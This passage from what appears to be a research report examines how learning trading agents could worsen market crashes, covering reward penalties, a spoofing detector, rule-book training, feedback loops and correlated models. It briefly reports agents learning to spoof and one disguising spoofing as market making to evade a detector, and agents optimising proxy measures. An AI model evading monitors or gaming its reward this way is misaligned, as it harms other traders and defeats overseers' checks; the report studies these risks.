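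With a lot of random trading, the programs traded cautiously for a different reason. If a bold trade did badly by chance, the program gave it a low rating and rarely tried it again, so the rating stayed too low. If the trade did well by chance, the program kept making it until the rating fell to a realistic level. Over time, the programs abandoned bold trades that would have been profitable on average.

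Compared with competitive trading, both kinds of learned restraint made the market less liquid and its prices less informative. Lower liquidity amplifies any selling that feeds on itself. But Dou and colleagues, who call their work a proof of concept, did not simulate a crash. Their model couldn't have produced a prolonged one, because each asset in it lasts for a single period. Their programs needed at least 20 million periods to settle. At one trade a second during American trading hours, that would take more than three years, although a firm could do the training in a simulator.

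Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion". He argues that colluding means having a secret agreement, and the researchers themselves say there was no agreement, communication or intent. The objection is fair if the question is whether anyone did wrong, but the loss of liquidity is the same whatever the behaviour is called.

### Penalties and caps

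The most direct remedy is to subtract harm from the reward:

reward = profit − κ × H

Here H measures harm to the market, and κ (kappa) is the penalty the developer sets for each unit of harm. In June 2026, Breeden raised the general idea as a question for the Bank of England's simulation work with other central banks, asking whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals.

The κ needed to deter the agent depends on what H measures. If H counts only the pension fund's $870 loss, κ must exceed 1.57 for the penalty to outweigh the agent's $1,370 profit. If H also counts the $500 lost by the other buyers, any κ above 1 is enough. But honest traders also gain at other people's expense. Someone who buys from a panicked seller at $98.00 and sells at $100.00 the next day profits from the panic but also helps to stop the fall. A penalty on other traders' losses would discourage this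 buying.

H is better defined as the agent's contribution to the drawdown. The predatory agent contributed one dollar, so κ must exceed $1,370 per dollar of drawdown to deter it. An agent that places a large bid before the fund sells can have a negative contribution, which turns the penalty into a bonus.

Choosing κ is awkward, because few people have a view on the right price for a dollar of drawdown. Constrained reinforcement learning lets the developer choose a tolerable amount of harm, d, instead:

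maximize expected profit, subject to expected H ≤ d

One common method keeps the penalty but adjusts κ during training, raising it while average harm is above the cap and lowering it when harm is below.

To limit an agent's contribution to crashes, the developer should cap its average effect over the worst days, because a cap on the average over all days is a weak safeguard. Suppose one policy adds 0.01 percentage points to the day's largest fall on each of 1,000 days, while another adds nothing on 999 days and ten points on the last. Both add 0.01 points on average, so a cap on the overall average can't distinguish them. A cap on the average over the worst 1% of days can, since that average is 0.01 points for the first policy and 1 point for the second.

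### Training against a detector

Byrd points out that penalties and restrictions work best when the harm is immediate and measurable. They work less well when nobody can define the harm precisely, when it lies outside the agent's task, or when it comes from a series of individually acceptable actions. All three conditions apply to deepening a crash. Byrd instead proposes training a separate network to recognize the unwanted behaviour from examples, then using its score to train the trading agent.

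The detector's input is an agent's last 20 order actions. Byrd trained and tested it on 2.6 million such sequences from the simulated market, of which about 3.2% came from spoofing. In the final test on roughly 520,000 new sequences, the chosen version missed one case of spoofing and raised 36 false alarms. That accuracy applies only to variations of a single spoofing program.

Byrd then used the score in two ways. The first multiplies the agent's profit on a trade by one minus the score, so a $1,000 profit with a score of 0.9 earns a reward of $100. In the second, the detector scores each action the agent is considering, and the agent becomes less likely to take suspicious ones. The table compares both with the unrestricted learner and with a learner that could only buy immediately, sell or wait. The last column leaves out the fast trader closest to the exchange.

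| Agent | Detector score | Agent's average daily profit | Average daily loss of the other nine fast traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 0.755 | $61,764 | $756,587 |
| Reward reduced by the score | 0.072 | $19,987 | $86,130 |
| Suspicious actions made less likely | 0.043 | $21,871 | $83,964 |
| Unable to place or cancel waiting orders | 0.000 | $405 | $1,776 |

The fast traders lost almost 90% less to the detector-trained agents than to the unrestricted one. Byrd concludes that the detector-trained agents earned respectable profits without learning to spoof, but the last column suggests more caution. Although these agents' scores are close to zero, the fast traders still lost nearly 50 times as much to them as to the agent that could not spoof, and more than half of the $158,853 they lost to the hand-written spoofing policy. Either some spoofing escaped the detector or the agents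 found another way to take money from the same traders. Byrd acknowledges that the method can only discourage behaviour that the detector recognizes. An agent might also learn to hide its spoofing, as one did in earlier work by Wang and Wellman by disguising its orders as market making.

Taking actions away from the agent prevented spoofing almost completely, but also eliminated more than 99% of the profit. It would do much less against crashes, because spoofing requires placing and cancelling orders, while an agent can deepen a fall just by selling, which every trading agent must be able to do. An agent that can't post bids also can't slow a fall by leaving them in the order book.

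### Training on a written rule book

Hall suggested training Flo on the rules that human traders have to follow. He took the idea from a 2022 paper by the AI company Anthropic, which trained a language model to judge its own answers against a written "constitution" and reported that the model became less harmful without becoming less helpful. A regulator or exchange could require agents to be trained in the same way, with its rule book as the constitution. Hall was not sure this had to be compulsory, because managers are already accountable for what their algorithms do.

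He also saw the work as ongoing. Firms would have to adapt the rules to their own models, correct behaviour that departed from the regulator's intention, and repeat the training so that the agent did not forget it (the next section explains why it might). They would also need to test whether the agent valued compliance or only avoided getting caught.

Existing rules on market abuse mainly target manipulation, so an agent could obey all of them and still sell into a falling market. Funds that used portfolio insurance in 1987 and investors with stop-loss orders did this without trying to mislead anyone. Even spoofing is a difficult case, because American law defines it by the intent to cancel an order. Byrd notes that the regulator's guidance excludes reckless conduct, so a learned agent that spoofs by accident may not be breaking the law. A useful rule book for agents would have to describe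 the orders they must avoid and the effects they must not cause.

The proposal also assumes that an agent will follow written instructions even when they cost it money. Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, provides some evidence that LLM agents do. He instructed agents running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to take on different roles in a simulated share market, such as value investor, momentum trader or market maker. When he varied the price from a tenth of the share's value to three and a half times that value, the value investors bought when the price was below the share's value and sold when it was above. The momentum traders focused more on recent price movements. Agents kept to their strategies even at a loss, and Lopez-Lira concludes that such models aim to follow instructions and do not pursue profit unless told to.

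That makes a written rule more promising for an LLM agent than for a program trained only on profit, but it also means the agent will carry out a destabilizing strategy if its user asks for one. Prices can also be wrong even when agents follow their instructions. In one of Lopez-Lira's markets, eight agents traded a share worth $28. The price rose towards $28 when trading began at $14, but stayed well above $28 for all 15 rounds when trading began at $56. Two of the eight agents had instructions to be optimistic, which may explain part of the difference.

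In the prompts Lopez-Lira describes, each agent has one strategy to follow. Adding a rule book would create a conflict when prices collapse, because the user asks for profit and a rule forbids the most profitable trade. These experiments did not test which instruction the agents would follow.

### Measuring harm during trading

Penalising an agent for drawdown requires comparing the market with and without the agent, which can't be done in a live market. The best alternative is to measure harm in a simulator during training, so that no measurement is needed once the agent is trading. This works only as well as the simulated traders imitate real ones.

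A firm could instead penalize something it can observe, such as the share of waiting bids that each order uses up. The choice of measure matters because a poor one can permit more selling as bids disappear. This happened in May 2010, when a sell program was limited to 9% of trading volume and volume soared. Hall warns that training targets whatever measure the reward contains, so a substitute that matches the real goal at first may later diverge from it.

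The detector needs only the agent's own orders, which are always available. Detecting sales that deepen a crash is harder and would also require order-book data, because a sale that is harmless in a deep market can do damage in an empty one. An LLM agent with a rule against worsening a disorderly fall would have to recognize such a fall, and like the lenders in the previous section, it may be unable to tell forced selling from bad news.

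### Learning from crashes that rarely happen

If crashes happen on one day in 1,000 on average, a training record of 1,000 days has a 37% chance of containing none. In such a record, even a very large κ has no effect because it multiplies a harm of zero, and a constrained agent meets its cap without learning anything about crashes.

Developers can simulate crashes and show them to the agent more often than they occur in real markets. Byrd did something similar with the detector, repeating the scarce examples of spoofing until they balanced the honest ones. If crashes make up 10% of training days instead of 0.1%, each should count for a hundredth as much when the developer calculates average profit and harm. Otherwise the agent will prepare for a market where crashes are a hundred times more common than they are. Hall also recommends deliberately searching for scenarios that make an agent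 misbehave, because a neural network's responses may change abruptly from one situation to the next.

However, including more crashes in training could teach a market-making agent to withdraw liquidity whenever prices fall, unless the reward also gives it credit for limiting the drawdown. An agent that bids during a fall often loses money at first. The learners in Dou and colleagues' noisy markets stopped making bold trades after bad luck, and a market-making agent might stop bidding in a crash in the same way.

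Written rules depend less on trading data, because a language model's training text includes accounts of past crashes and a rule can cover a situation that never appeared in the price record. It is harder to know whether the model would apply the rule correctly in a real crash, since few language models have been used to trade during one.

### One agent's share of a joint fall

A penalty can deter an agent from selling even when the agent causes only a small percentage of the fall. Suppose 400 equal agents together cause a company worth $1 billion to lose 9.6% of its value. On average, each agent causes 0.024 percentage points of the fall, or $240,000 of lost value. An agent with $50,000 of shares saves at most $4,800 by selling before the fall. If H is the lost value in dollars, a κ of just over 0.02 makes the sale unattractive.

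Detecting such a small effect is the harder problem. If the price typically moves by 1.5% a day, distinguishing an effect of 0.024 percentage points from chance takes about (2 × 1.5 / 0.024)² = 15,625 days, or 62 years of trading. A simulator can detect the effect much faster by repeating each day with the same news and random orders, which cancels most of the chance variation.

Even with a perfect simulator, the measured harm from each agent may be zero although the agents together caused the whole fall in price. If the 400 agents try to sell far more shares than anyone will buy, removing any one of them leaves the lowest price unchanged. The best solution is to train the agents as a group and penalise each of them for the joint effect. A supplier whose model trades in 400 accounts could do this with 400 copies. It can't include rival firms' agents in the training without knowing their policies,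 and agents from different firms may well sell at the same time, as a later section discusses.

Detectors and written rules avoid this calculation. A rule against selling at any price when most bids have vanished applies to each of the 400 agents, however little each one contributes to a crash. But it also stops sales that would have done no harm.

### The cost of accepting a penalty alone

In Byrd's experiment, the detector-trained agents earned about a third as much as the unrestricted one. Hall's point that capital follows performance applies here too, so investors comparing the two results would probably move their money to the firm with the unrestricted agent. Over time, the market could end up with fewer restrained agents, and constraining one firm's agent might then barely change the risk of a crash.

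A firm still has selfish reasons to accept some restraint. The unrestricted agent occasionally suffered catastrophic losses, and both kinds of detector training eliminated them. Getting caught spoofing can also be expensive. Byrd cites a record settlement of $920 million in 2020. Finally, a penalty that applies only in a crash costs the firm nothing on most days.

These reasons are weakest for lawful selling in a crash. The firm avoids a loss by selling and faces no fine, while the benefit of holding back goes mostly to other people. A common requirement would remove much of the disadvantage of holding back, which is why Byrd suggests that regulators recommend or require a set of detectors. But a requirement would not bind traders outside the regulator's reach, and if every firm used the same detectors, their agents would have the same blind spots.

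## Does continual learning make agents exaggerate market conditions?

If a firm lets an agent keep learning once it starts trading, later updates can undo the pre-trading training described in the previous section. Those updates also use prices that the agent helped to set. An agent that forecasts a fall will sell, its sales lower the price, and the lower price enters the next round of training data as evidence that the forecast was right. How much this loop exaggerates a fall depends on how much the learning agents' trades move the price and how quickly the agents learn.

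### A forecast that learns from its own effect

A small linear model shows how the loop works. Time moves in steps, which could be seconds or days. Let r(t) be the return, the percentage change in price during step t, and let m(t) be the agents' shared forecast of the next return. After each step, the agents move their forecast part of the way towards the return they have just seen:

m(t) = (1 − g)·m(t−1) + g·r(t)

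The learning speed, g, lies between 0 and 1. The agents buy when the forecast is positive and sell when it is negative, and their orders move the price:

r(t) = a·m(t−1) + shock

Here a is the price change caused by the agents' combined trading, divided by the change they forecast. If a is 0.8, a forecast of −1% leads to enough selling to lower the price by 0.8%. The shock is everything else that moves the price.

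Suppose a is 0.8, the forecast starts at zero and bad news lowers the price by 1%. At g = 0.5 the forecast becomes −0.5%, so the agents' selling lowers the price by another 0.4% in the next step. The forecast then moves to −0.45%, halfway between −0.5% and −0.4%, and the following fall is 0.36%. Each further fall is 1 − g(1 − a) times the one before, in this case 90%. Added together, the original shock and the later falls come to 1/(1 − a) times the shock, or 5%. The learning speed has dropped out of the total. (The push a plays the same role as the loop gain in the stop-loss calculation, where 0.8 also turned one dollar into five.)

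| Steps after the shock | Total fall, fast learning (g = 0.5) | Total fall, slow learning (g = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.4% | 1.04% |
| 10 | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| 50 | 4.98% | 2.6% |
| 200 | 5.0% | 4.5% |

The effect halves every seven steps with fast learning and every 69 steps with slow learning. Fast learners therefore do most of their selling soon after the shock, when other investors may still be raising cash. If buyers stop the fall after ten steps, it totals 3.6% with fast learning and 1.4% with slow learning. The model holds *a* constant, but concentrated selling is more likely to empty the order book, which would raise *a*.

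When a is above one, the fall never dies out. At a = 1.2, each fall is 10% larger than the last with fast learning, so the falls double about every seven steps. With slow learning, each fall is 1% larger than the last, so doubling takes about 70 steps. Slow learning gives people more time to intervene but doesn't remove the instability.

The problem would not show up in the agents' own records. When a = 0.8, every return after the shock is in the direction they forecast and 80% of the size they forecast. That record makes them look skilled, even though no news arrived after the first step.

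Turning off learning doesn't necessarily stop the feedback loop either. The first equation is also a moving average, which an ordinary momentum program recalculates at every step without learning anything. An agent with frozen weights (the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts) can still take recent returns as an input. It will then keep selling in response to price falls that its own sales caused. The same applies to an LLM agent that reads the latest prices.

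### When retraining settles down

Computer scientists study such loops as performative prediction, in which predictions change the outcomes they predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give stock prices as one example. They analyse a developer who repeatedly deploys a model, collects the resulting data and refits the model. Retraining settles if it reaches what they call a performatively stable model, one that is already the best fit to the data its own use generates.

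Whether it gets there depends on three quantities. The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. The second, γ, measures how sharply the training error curves upwards as the model moves away from the best fit, and β limits how quickly the slope of the error changes when the model or the data change. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

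ε < γ/β

Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For a simple forecast trained on squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition becomes ε < 1. In the linear model with g = 1, where the agents refit completely at every step, ε is the size of a, so the theorem gives the same limit of one. If the condition fails, or the error lacks the required curvature or smoothness, retraining may never settle.

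A retraining loop can settle on a stable forecast and still exaggerate the condition it predicts. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a biased coin whose bias grows with the forecast. Suppose the coin comes up heads 60% of the time when nobody acts on a forecast, and each percentage point of forecast above 50% adds 0.3 points to the chance of heads. The first model forecasts 60%. Using it raises the true chance to 63%, retraining on the new data raises it to 63.9%, and the sequence settles at about 64.3%. The forecast is then exactly right, but the coin's bias is 14.3 points above 50% instead of 10, or 43% larger than it would be without forecasts.

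Accounting for the model's influence makes the exaggeration worse in this example. A developer who minimized the forecast's average error, including its effect on the coin, would choose 75%. A more extreme forecast makes the coin more predictable, and this gain outweighs the forecast's own inaccuracy. Teaching a trading agent about its price impact therefore won't calm the market unless the training objective also discourages the agent from using that impact.

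Trading agents often break the theorem's conditions. Many place an order only when a forecast passes a threshold, so a tiny change in the forecast can cause a large change in trading. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such jumps are common in practice and gives a case where the retrained model's forecast alternates between 0 and 1 forever. In that case, a forecast of at least one half makes the outcome 0 and a lower forecast makes it 1, so each retrained model is wrong as soon as the developer deploys it. The curvature condition also fits neural networks poorly, because their error can have many separate low points. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) relaxes that condition but needs a stronger one on how the data respond to the model.

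#### Several firms learning from the same price

When several firms trade the same share, their effects on its price add up. Suppose three firms each have agents that respond to a 1% fall by selling enough to lower the price another 0.4%. An initial 1% fall grows to about 1.7% with one firm in the market and to 5% with two. With all three, each fall causes another 1.2 times as large, so the decline keeps accelerating. Yet each firm could test its own agents alone and find them comfortably stable.

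Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, extend this reasoning to firms that affect each other unequally. They build a matrix in which each entry measures how strongly one learner can shift another's best model. The matrix's spectral radius is the factor by which the network eventually multiplies a disturbance on each round of retraining. If this factor is below one, repeated retraining settles on a single equilibrium from any starting point. The layout of the network also matters. If firm A's trades affect firm B's data but nothing B does reaches A, a disturbance cannot circulate between them and grow.

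Above the threshold of one, Mahrous and Di Pietro construct worst-case systems in which no retraining method that uses only a firm's own information can prevent losses from mounting steadily for a long time. Other systems above the threshold may still settle. The October 2026 preprint mentions algorithmic trading as an example, but its proofs do not establish how close any real market is to the threshold.

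In the linear model, learning speed affects how fast a fall develops but not whether it grows. When the feedback runs in the opposite direction, learning speed can also determine whether swings grow. If agents expect a rise tomorrow and buy today, their buying may use up the rise they expected, so a is negative. A moderately negative a dampens shocks, but fast learners can overshoot, first selling too much and then buying too much. The swings grow once a is below −3 with g = 0.5, or below −39 with g = 0.05.

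In *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, Piliouras and Yu (2022) study this self-defeating kind of feedback, with competing hedge funds as their motivating example. They prove that the learners settle if they learn slowly enough relative to their combined influence. At any fixed learning speed, though, enough combined influence can produce chaos, in which tiny initial differences lead to unpredictable paths. Limiting learning speed would therefore prevent this kind of instability but only delay the kind caused by trend-following. A regulator would need to know which kind of feedback dominates, and this may change between a calm day and a crash.

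### Forgetting old crises and overweighting new ones

Each update changes an agent's weights to reduce its error on the latest data. Those weights also hold what the agent learned earlier, and the update doesn't penalize errors on older examples unless they are still in the training data. Hall mentions the extreme case, catastrophic forgetting, in which new training completely overwrites earlier relationships. After several calm years, an agent may have lost whatever it learned about crises, including any restraint its developer trained into it.

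During a crisis, the agent risks giving too much weight to the latest data. In the linear model with g = 0.5, the last three returns account for 87.5% of the forecast. Within a few steps, the forecast depends almost entirely on returns from the crisis, including the part of the fall that the agents caused.

Adjusting the learning speed can't solve both problems. Suppose each step is a trading day and the last crisis was 1,000 days ago, or about four years. With g = 0.05, data at least that old have essentially no effect on the forecast. With g = 0.001, they still make up 37% of it, but the forecast would take 693 days to move halfway to a new level after a change in conditions. Hall described this as a trade-off between stability and plasticity that people also face, and judged in 2024 that deep learning handled it worse than people do.

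*Once Burned, Twice Shy?* (Zhu, Vyetrenko and colleagues, 2023) provides the closest experimental evidence on the value of remembering crises. It simulates a market with 50 value traders who knew roughly what the share was worth, 500 small traders who bought and sold at random, a market maker, and a few traders who followed recent price movements. The most aggressive trend-followers could push the price above or below its fundamental value, and the paper defines a bubble as a lasting gap of more than 2%.

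Zhu and colleagues trained five reinforcement-learning agents in this market, all rewarded only for profit. One was trained without bubbles, and the others had a bubble in 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of their training runs. The researchers tested each agent 1,000 times in new conditions chosen to produce bubbles. The agent trained without bubbles had learned to follow short-term trends, and in one detailed example it doubled the gap between price and value. The agent trained with a bubble in every run traded against large price moves. On average, bubbles in its tests were 20% smaller and 26% shorter than in tests of the agent trained without them, and it earned 99% of its starting cash, compared with 45%.

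So an agent doesn't always need a penalty to learn stabilizing behaviour. Profit alone was enough here once the training data contained crises. Zhu and colleagues infer that markets might cycle, with bubbles becoming more likely again as traders' memories fade. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, because they trained separate agents and never let an experienced one forget. They also tested the agents only in bubble conditions. An agent trained only on bubbles may do badly in a calm market, which would give its owner a reason to retrain it on calm data.

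### Simulated markets with faster learners

Economists simulated markets of learning traders long before deep learning. In the Santa Fe artificial stock market, which Arthur, Holland and colleagues described in 1997, each trader kept a set of forecasting rules, used the ones that had worked best, and occasionally replaced the worst with altered copies of the better ones. When traders revised their rules slowly, the price stayed close to what economic theory predicts for fully informed investors. When they revised them more often, many began to trade on past price patterns, and temporary bubbles and crashes appeared. Ehrentreich later re-examined the program and argued that much of the pattern trading came from a bias in how it altered the rules, not from the speed of learning. This weakens the result as evidence that faster learning causes bubbles and crashes.

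In *Short-Memory Traders and Their Impact on Group Learning in Financial Markets* (2002), LeBaron varied how much history simulated traders used to judge a strategy, to see whether those who looked only at recent data would lose their money and disappear. They survived and made the market more volatile. In related simulations where every trader had a long memory, the price settled near its theoretical level. The short-memory traders survived partly because they created the unstable conditions in which recent data seemed most relevant.

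In *Stock price formation* (2019), Lussange, Bourgeois-Gironde and colleagues tested the effect of learning speed with 500 reinforcement learners trading one stock. Each agent used one learning algorithm to forecast the price and another to choose its orders. Agents could hold shares or cash but not sell short. They had 1,000 steps to learn before the measured period, which covered about ten years of daily trading. The researchers ran each version of the market 20 times. An earlier paper, *Stock market microstructure inference via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019), reports fitting the same simulator to London Stock Exchange data from 2008 to 2018.

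The researchers first doubled the learning rate of a growing share of the agents, up to 80%. In a separate test, they multiplied every agent's learning rate by a factor of 0.5 to 2.5. In both tests, faster learning left weekly, monthly and six-month volatility roughly unchanged, but crashes, defined as price falls of more than 20%, became much more frequent. Bankruptcies rose only slightly. A supervisor who judged the market by its volatility would have missed the growing risk of a crash.

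The linear model does not predict more crashes without more volatility. In that model, doubling g from 0.125 to 0.25, with a at 0.8, raises weekly volatility by about a quarter. A reinforcement learner's learning rate isn't the same as g, but the discrepancy suggests a different mechanism, perhaps rare moments when many agents learn the same lesson at once. Lussange and colleagues do not identify a mechanism.

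In another experiment, a growing share of the agents copied the latest order of whichever agent was richest at the time. Crashes became far more frequent and trading volume collapsed, but volatility barely changed until half of the agents were copying. The gap between bids and offers, which is normally smaller in a healthier market, narrowed until about 60% were copying. About 23% of agents went bankrupt regardless of how many copied. When agents copied the poorest surviving trader instead, crashes also increased sharply, and more than 70% of agents went bankrupt once over a fifth were copying.

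Replacing learners with agents that traded at random had the opposite effect. Volume increased, volatility fell, and crashes almost disappeared once more than half of the agents traded randomly. Bankruptcies fell from 23% to 19% when 80% of the agents were random. This is probably partly because random agents give other traders someone to trade with and don't respond to past prices. In the linear model, replacing half of the learners might halve a from 0.8 to 0.4, which would cut the eventual fall after a 1% shock from 5% to 1.7%.

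The most successful tenth of the agents relied more on their estimates of fundamental value, while the least successful tenth relied more on past prices. The least successful agents' policies were also more alike than those of the most successful. Competition might therefore reduce trend-following over time, but in these runs it did not do so fast enough to prevent the extra crashes. The market moved in daily steps, so the results concern prolonged falls and provide little evidence about flash crashes.

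### Frozen agents under the same shock

A firm could avoid this by freezing the agent after its initial training, but a frozen policy keeps acting on relationships that may no longer hold. *EarnHFT* (2024) reports that agents trained on one trend in cryptocurrency prices tend to suffer huge losses when the trend changes dramatically. *FineFT* (2025) gives the example of late 2022, when sharp increases in American interest rates moved markets into states that agents had not encountered in training. Both papers use these failures to motivate new trading methods, which is a reason to emphasize them, but the problem is well known.

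The losses can also harm the rest of the market, because an agent that keeps buying with borrowed money on an outdated forecast may eventually be forced to sell. The programs that deepened the crashes of 1987 and 2010 did not learn while trading. Other traders can also predict and exploit a fixed policy more easily, for instance by selling just before the agent does.

Few studies directly compare agents that keep learning with frozen agents, which have stopped. In *Reinforcement Learning in Agent-Based Market Simulation*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2024) simulated a market with four market makers and ten agents that traded only at the best available price. Each learned its own policy over ten hours of simulated trading, at one step a second. The researchers then compared three groups: trained agents that kept learning for another ten hours, frozen copies of the same agents, and agents with no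 training. They repeated the comparison from ten random starting points.

To create shocks, a separate program sold 30,000 shares a second for five seconds, 88 times in all, with a 400-second wait between sales. With untrained agents, the price dropped and stayed down. With frozen agents, it returned to its level before the sale, and with learning agents, it only partly recovered.

The market makers' behaviour explains much of the difference. When sales had used up the bids, the learning market makers quoted prices further from the middle of the market and shifted their quotes down. In a second experiment, Yao and colleagues changed the other agents' goals so that they leaned towards selling for thousands of seconds, and later towards buying. After training through these periods, the market makers set their quotes as if a falling price would keep falling and a rising price would keep rising.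 Market makers without this extra training did not skew their quotes either way on average. The learning agents had begun to extrapolate the latest trend, much as the linear forecast does.

The learning agents look better on another measure, excess kurtosis, which reflects how much of the variation in returns comes from rare, extreme moves and is zero for a bell curve. For one-second returns, Yao and colleagues found an average of about 10 with learning agents and 143 with frozen ones, compared with 92 in data on three real shares. The market with learning agents therefore had far fewer moves that were extreme relative to its ordinary ones, but we cannot tell from kurtosis which market had the larger falls in dollars.

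Yao and colleagues see the partial recovery as realistic because large sales in real markets usually have a lasting effect on the price. Whether it is desirable depends on the reason for the sale. These sales were not prompted by news, so the full recovery that the frozen agents produced was the better outcome. If the company had really lost value, frozen market makers would have kept bidding too much and might have run out of money. The artificial shocks also came at regular intervals, which makes them easier to learn from than a crisis that happens once in several years.

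### Controls on what and when an agent learns

The simplest protection against forgetting is replay, which mixes stored examples of past crises into each update. Zhu and colleagues found that agents with more crisis experience behaved better in new crises, which supports this approach. However, their agents learned in a simulator that reacted to their orders, and a recorded crisis doesn't. The stored episodes should also include the recovery, because an agent trained repeatedly on only the first ten minutes of past crashes would learn mainly that selling early is profitable.

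Replay does not remove the agents' own effect on the newest data. A firm could estimate that effect and subtract it before each update. If the agents in the linear model did this perfectly, a 1% shock would lead to a total fall of 1.8% instead of 5% at a = 0.8, and 2.2% instead of an endless fall at a = 1.2. But a firm knows only its own orders. If each of the three firms with a push of 0.4 subtracts its own effect and treats the other two firms' effects as news, the price still falls 7% before it stops. Price impact is also hard to estimate during a crash.

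Capping how far each update can move the forecast differs from slow learning because it discards part of an extreme observation. With g = 0.5 and a cap of 0.05 percentage points per step, a 1% shock moves the forecast to −0.05% instead of −0.5%, and at a = 0.8 the total fall is 1.4%. But the agent would need at least 20 steps to learn a lasting drop of one percentage point in the average return.

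At a = 1.2, the forecast still reaches −0.5% with the cap, only about 24 steps later, because small changes in the same direction add up. Yao and colleagues trained their agents with proximal policy optimization, a standard method that already restricts how much a single update changes a policy, and the market makers still came to follow the trend. A more useful cap would limit how far an agent can move in total from the last version that someone checked. In the linear model, that would at least keep the agents' push on the price from growing at every step.

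**Review before each update.** If a person or an automatic test must approve each new version, the firm can reject one that sells more heavily into falls. The reviewer should give the old and new versions the same stored crises and compare their orders. Comparing forecasts with recent prices isn't enough, because an agent that moves the price will seem accurate. A later section discusses whether tests on stored crises can establish that the updated agent is safe. Review is practical for a model that the firm refits every night or week. An agent that updates every few seconds leaves no time for it, so the firm would have to collect the data during the day and apply the changes later.

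For an LLM agent, the review would also have to cover its instructions and its stored record of earlier trades.

Freezing learning when prices start to move violently is meant as a precaution, but it can make a fall worse if it comes too late. In the linear model with a = 0.8 and g = 0.5, suppose the firms freeze learning one step late, after the shock has already moved the forecast to −0.5%. The agents keep expecting a fall of 0.5% at every step, and their selling lowers the price by 0.4% each time. Including the initial shock, the total fall reaches 5% after ten steps and 9% after 20, as long as the agents still have shares to sell. If they had kept learning, their forecast would have faded and the fall would have stopped at 5%.

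At a = 1.2, freezing late is still better than continuing to learn, because the falls stay the same size instead of growing. Firms can't know which case they are in while the price is falling, but they can avoid the problem by restoring a forecast or policy saved before the stress began. In the model, restoring the original forecast of zero right after the shock would end the fall at 1%.

A saved policy can still react to recent prices, so the firm needs to check how it trades when prices fall before relying on it. The policy will also be wrong if the shock reflects a lasting change. The firm then has to decide when to let its agents resume learning, and whether to train them on data from the hours when they were selling.

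## Will agents built by different firms sell at the same time?

A firm can review every update to its own agent and still know nothing about the other agents in the market. If many agents sell at the same moment, they can empty the order book even though each agent's policy looks sensible by itself. Economists often use "herding" only for traders who ignore their own information and copy others. Here it means many traders taking the same action at the same time, for any reason, because agents that reason alike can sell together without observing one another.

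### What separate agents have in common

Firms that never speak to each other may use the same language model. Different developers also train their models on much of the same public text and adjust them with similar methods. Firms that use reinforcement learning often train their agents on the same price records with one of a few standard algorithms. While trading, the agents may all receive the same headline within seconds.

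Risk rules and similar holdings can also synchronise agents. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of trading systems built on language models, warns that similar agents could hit their stop-losses together. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market in which all agents began with the same portfolio, so they ran out of cash or shares at similar moments whichever model they used.

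Firms can write different trading rules and still end up with similar agents. A neural network first turns prices and orders into an internal summary, then maps that summary to a trade. In *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets*, Qiu and Han (2026) model agents this way to study how similar summaries can destabilise a market. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) points out that people who place their own orders may also share an influence none of them can see, because many may privately consult the same AI forecaster.

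### The arithmetic of correlated orders

Suppose the orders of N agents each have variance σ², and the average correlation between two agents' orders is ρ. A correlation of 0 means the orders are unrelated, and 1 means they always move together. The variance of the average order is then

σ² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

For independent agents, it would be σ² divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent agents that would vary as much as these N:

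effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With 400 agents and ρ = 0.1, the effective number is 400/40.9, or about ten. Another 400 agents would raise it by only 0.1, because it can never exceed 1/ρ.

If each of the 400 agents buys or sells 100 shares with equal probability, their trades partly cancel. The table gives the typical size (one standard deviation) of the net purchase or sale, in shares.

| Correlation ρ | Effective number of agents | Typical net order, in shares |
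|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 2,000 |
| 0.01 | 80 | 4,500 |
| 0.1 | 9.8 | 12,800 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 28,300 |
| 1 | 1 | 40,000 |

The invented order book in the first section had bids for a total of 4,500 shares. At a correlation of only 0.1, a typical net sale is nearly three times that many.

An average correlation can also hide the days that matter for crashes, when the agents all sell together. Suppose the agents act independently on 90% of days, and on the other 10% they either all buy or all sell. Their correlation over the year is 0.1, so the formula treats them as equivalent to ten independent agents, even though they act as one on the days when they all sell.

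Correlated selling also strengthens the feedback described in the previous section, because every agent's next forecast will reflect the price fall they caused together. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) presents a model in which these two effects and people's growing dependence on AI reinforce one another.

### How alike language models are

Ross and colleagues gave seven language models the same 64 market scenarios, which differed in the gap between price and value, the recent trend, the volatility and the analysts' views. They asked each model five times per scenario and averaged its answers. Competent traders will all buy shares priced below their value, so the researchers first removed the part of each model's trading that the gap between price and value explained. They then measured how closely the rest of the trading matched within each of the 21 pairs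 of models.

Pairs of more capable models matched more closely, with capability measured by scores on two general benchmarks that don't test trading. Depending on the benchmark, capability and a shared developer together explained 48% or 58% of the variation between pairs. The remainder had a variance of 0.021 for a single model, and averaging over more models, however many, could not reduce it below 0.010. By the formula above, even a very large group of these models would count as only about two independent ones.

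Sharing a developer made no detectable difference. Ross and colleagues conclude that using more suppliers would not address the main cause, but their data are too thin to support this. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, but its 21 pairs come from only seven of them, so just three pairs share a developer. The link with capability is better supported but also uncertain, because each model appears in six of the pairs and weak models may differ from the rest only in being erratic.

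Research outside trading has also found similarities between models. Ross and colleagues cite two studies: Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found roughly 60% agreement on wrong answers, and Goel and colleagues found that agreement rose with capability. Wang and Saxena cite a study in which share-price predictions from eight models tended to move together.

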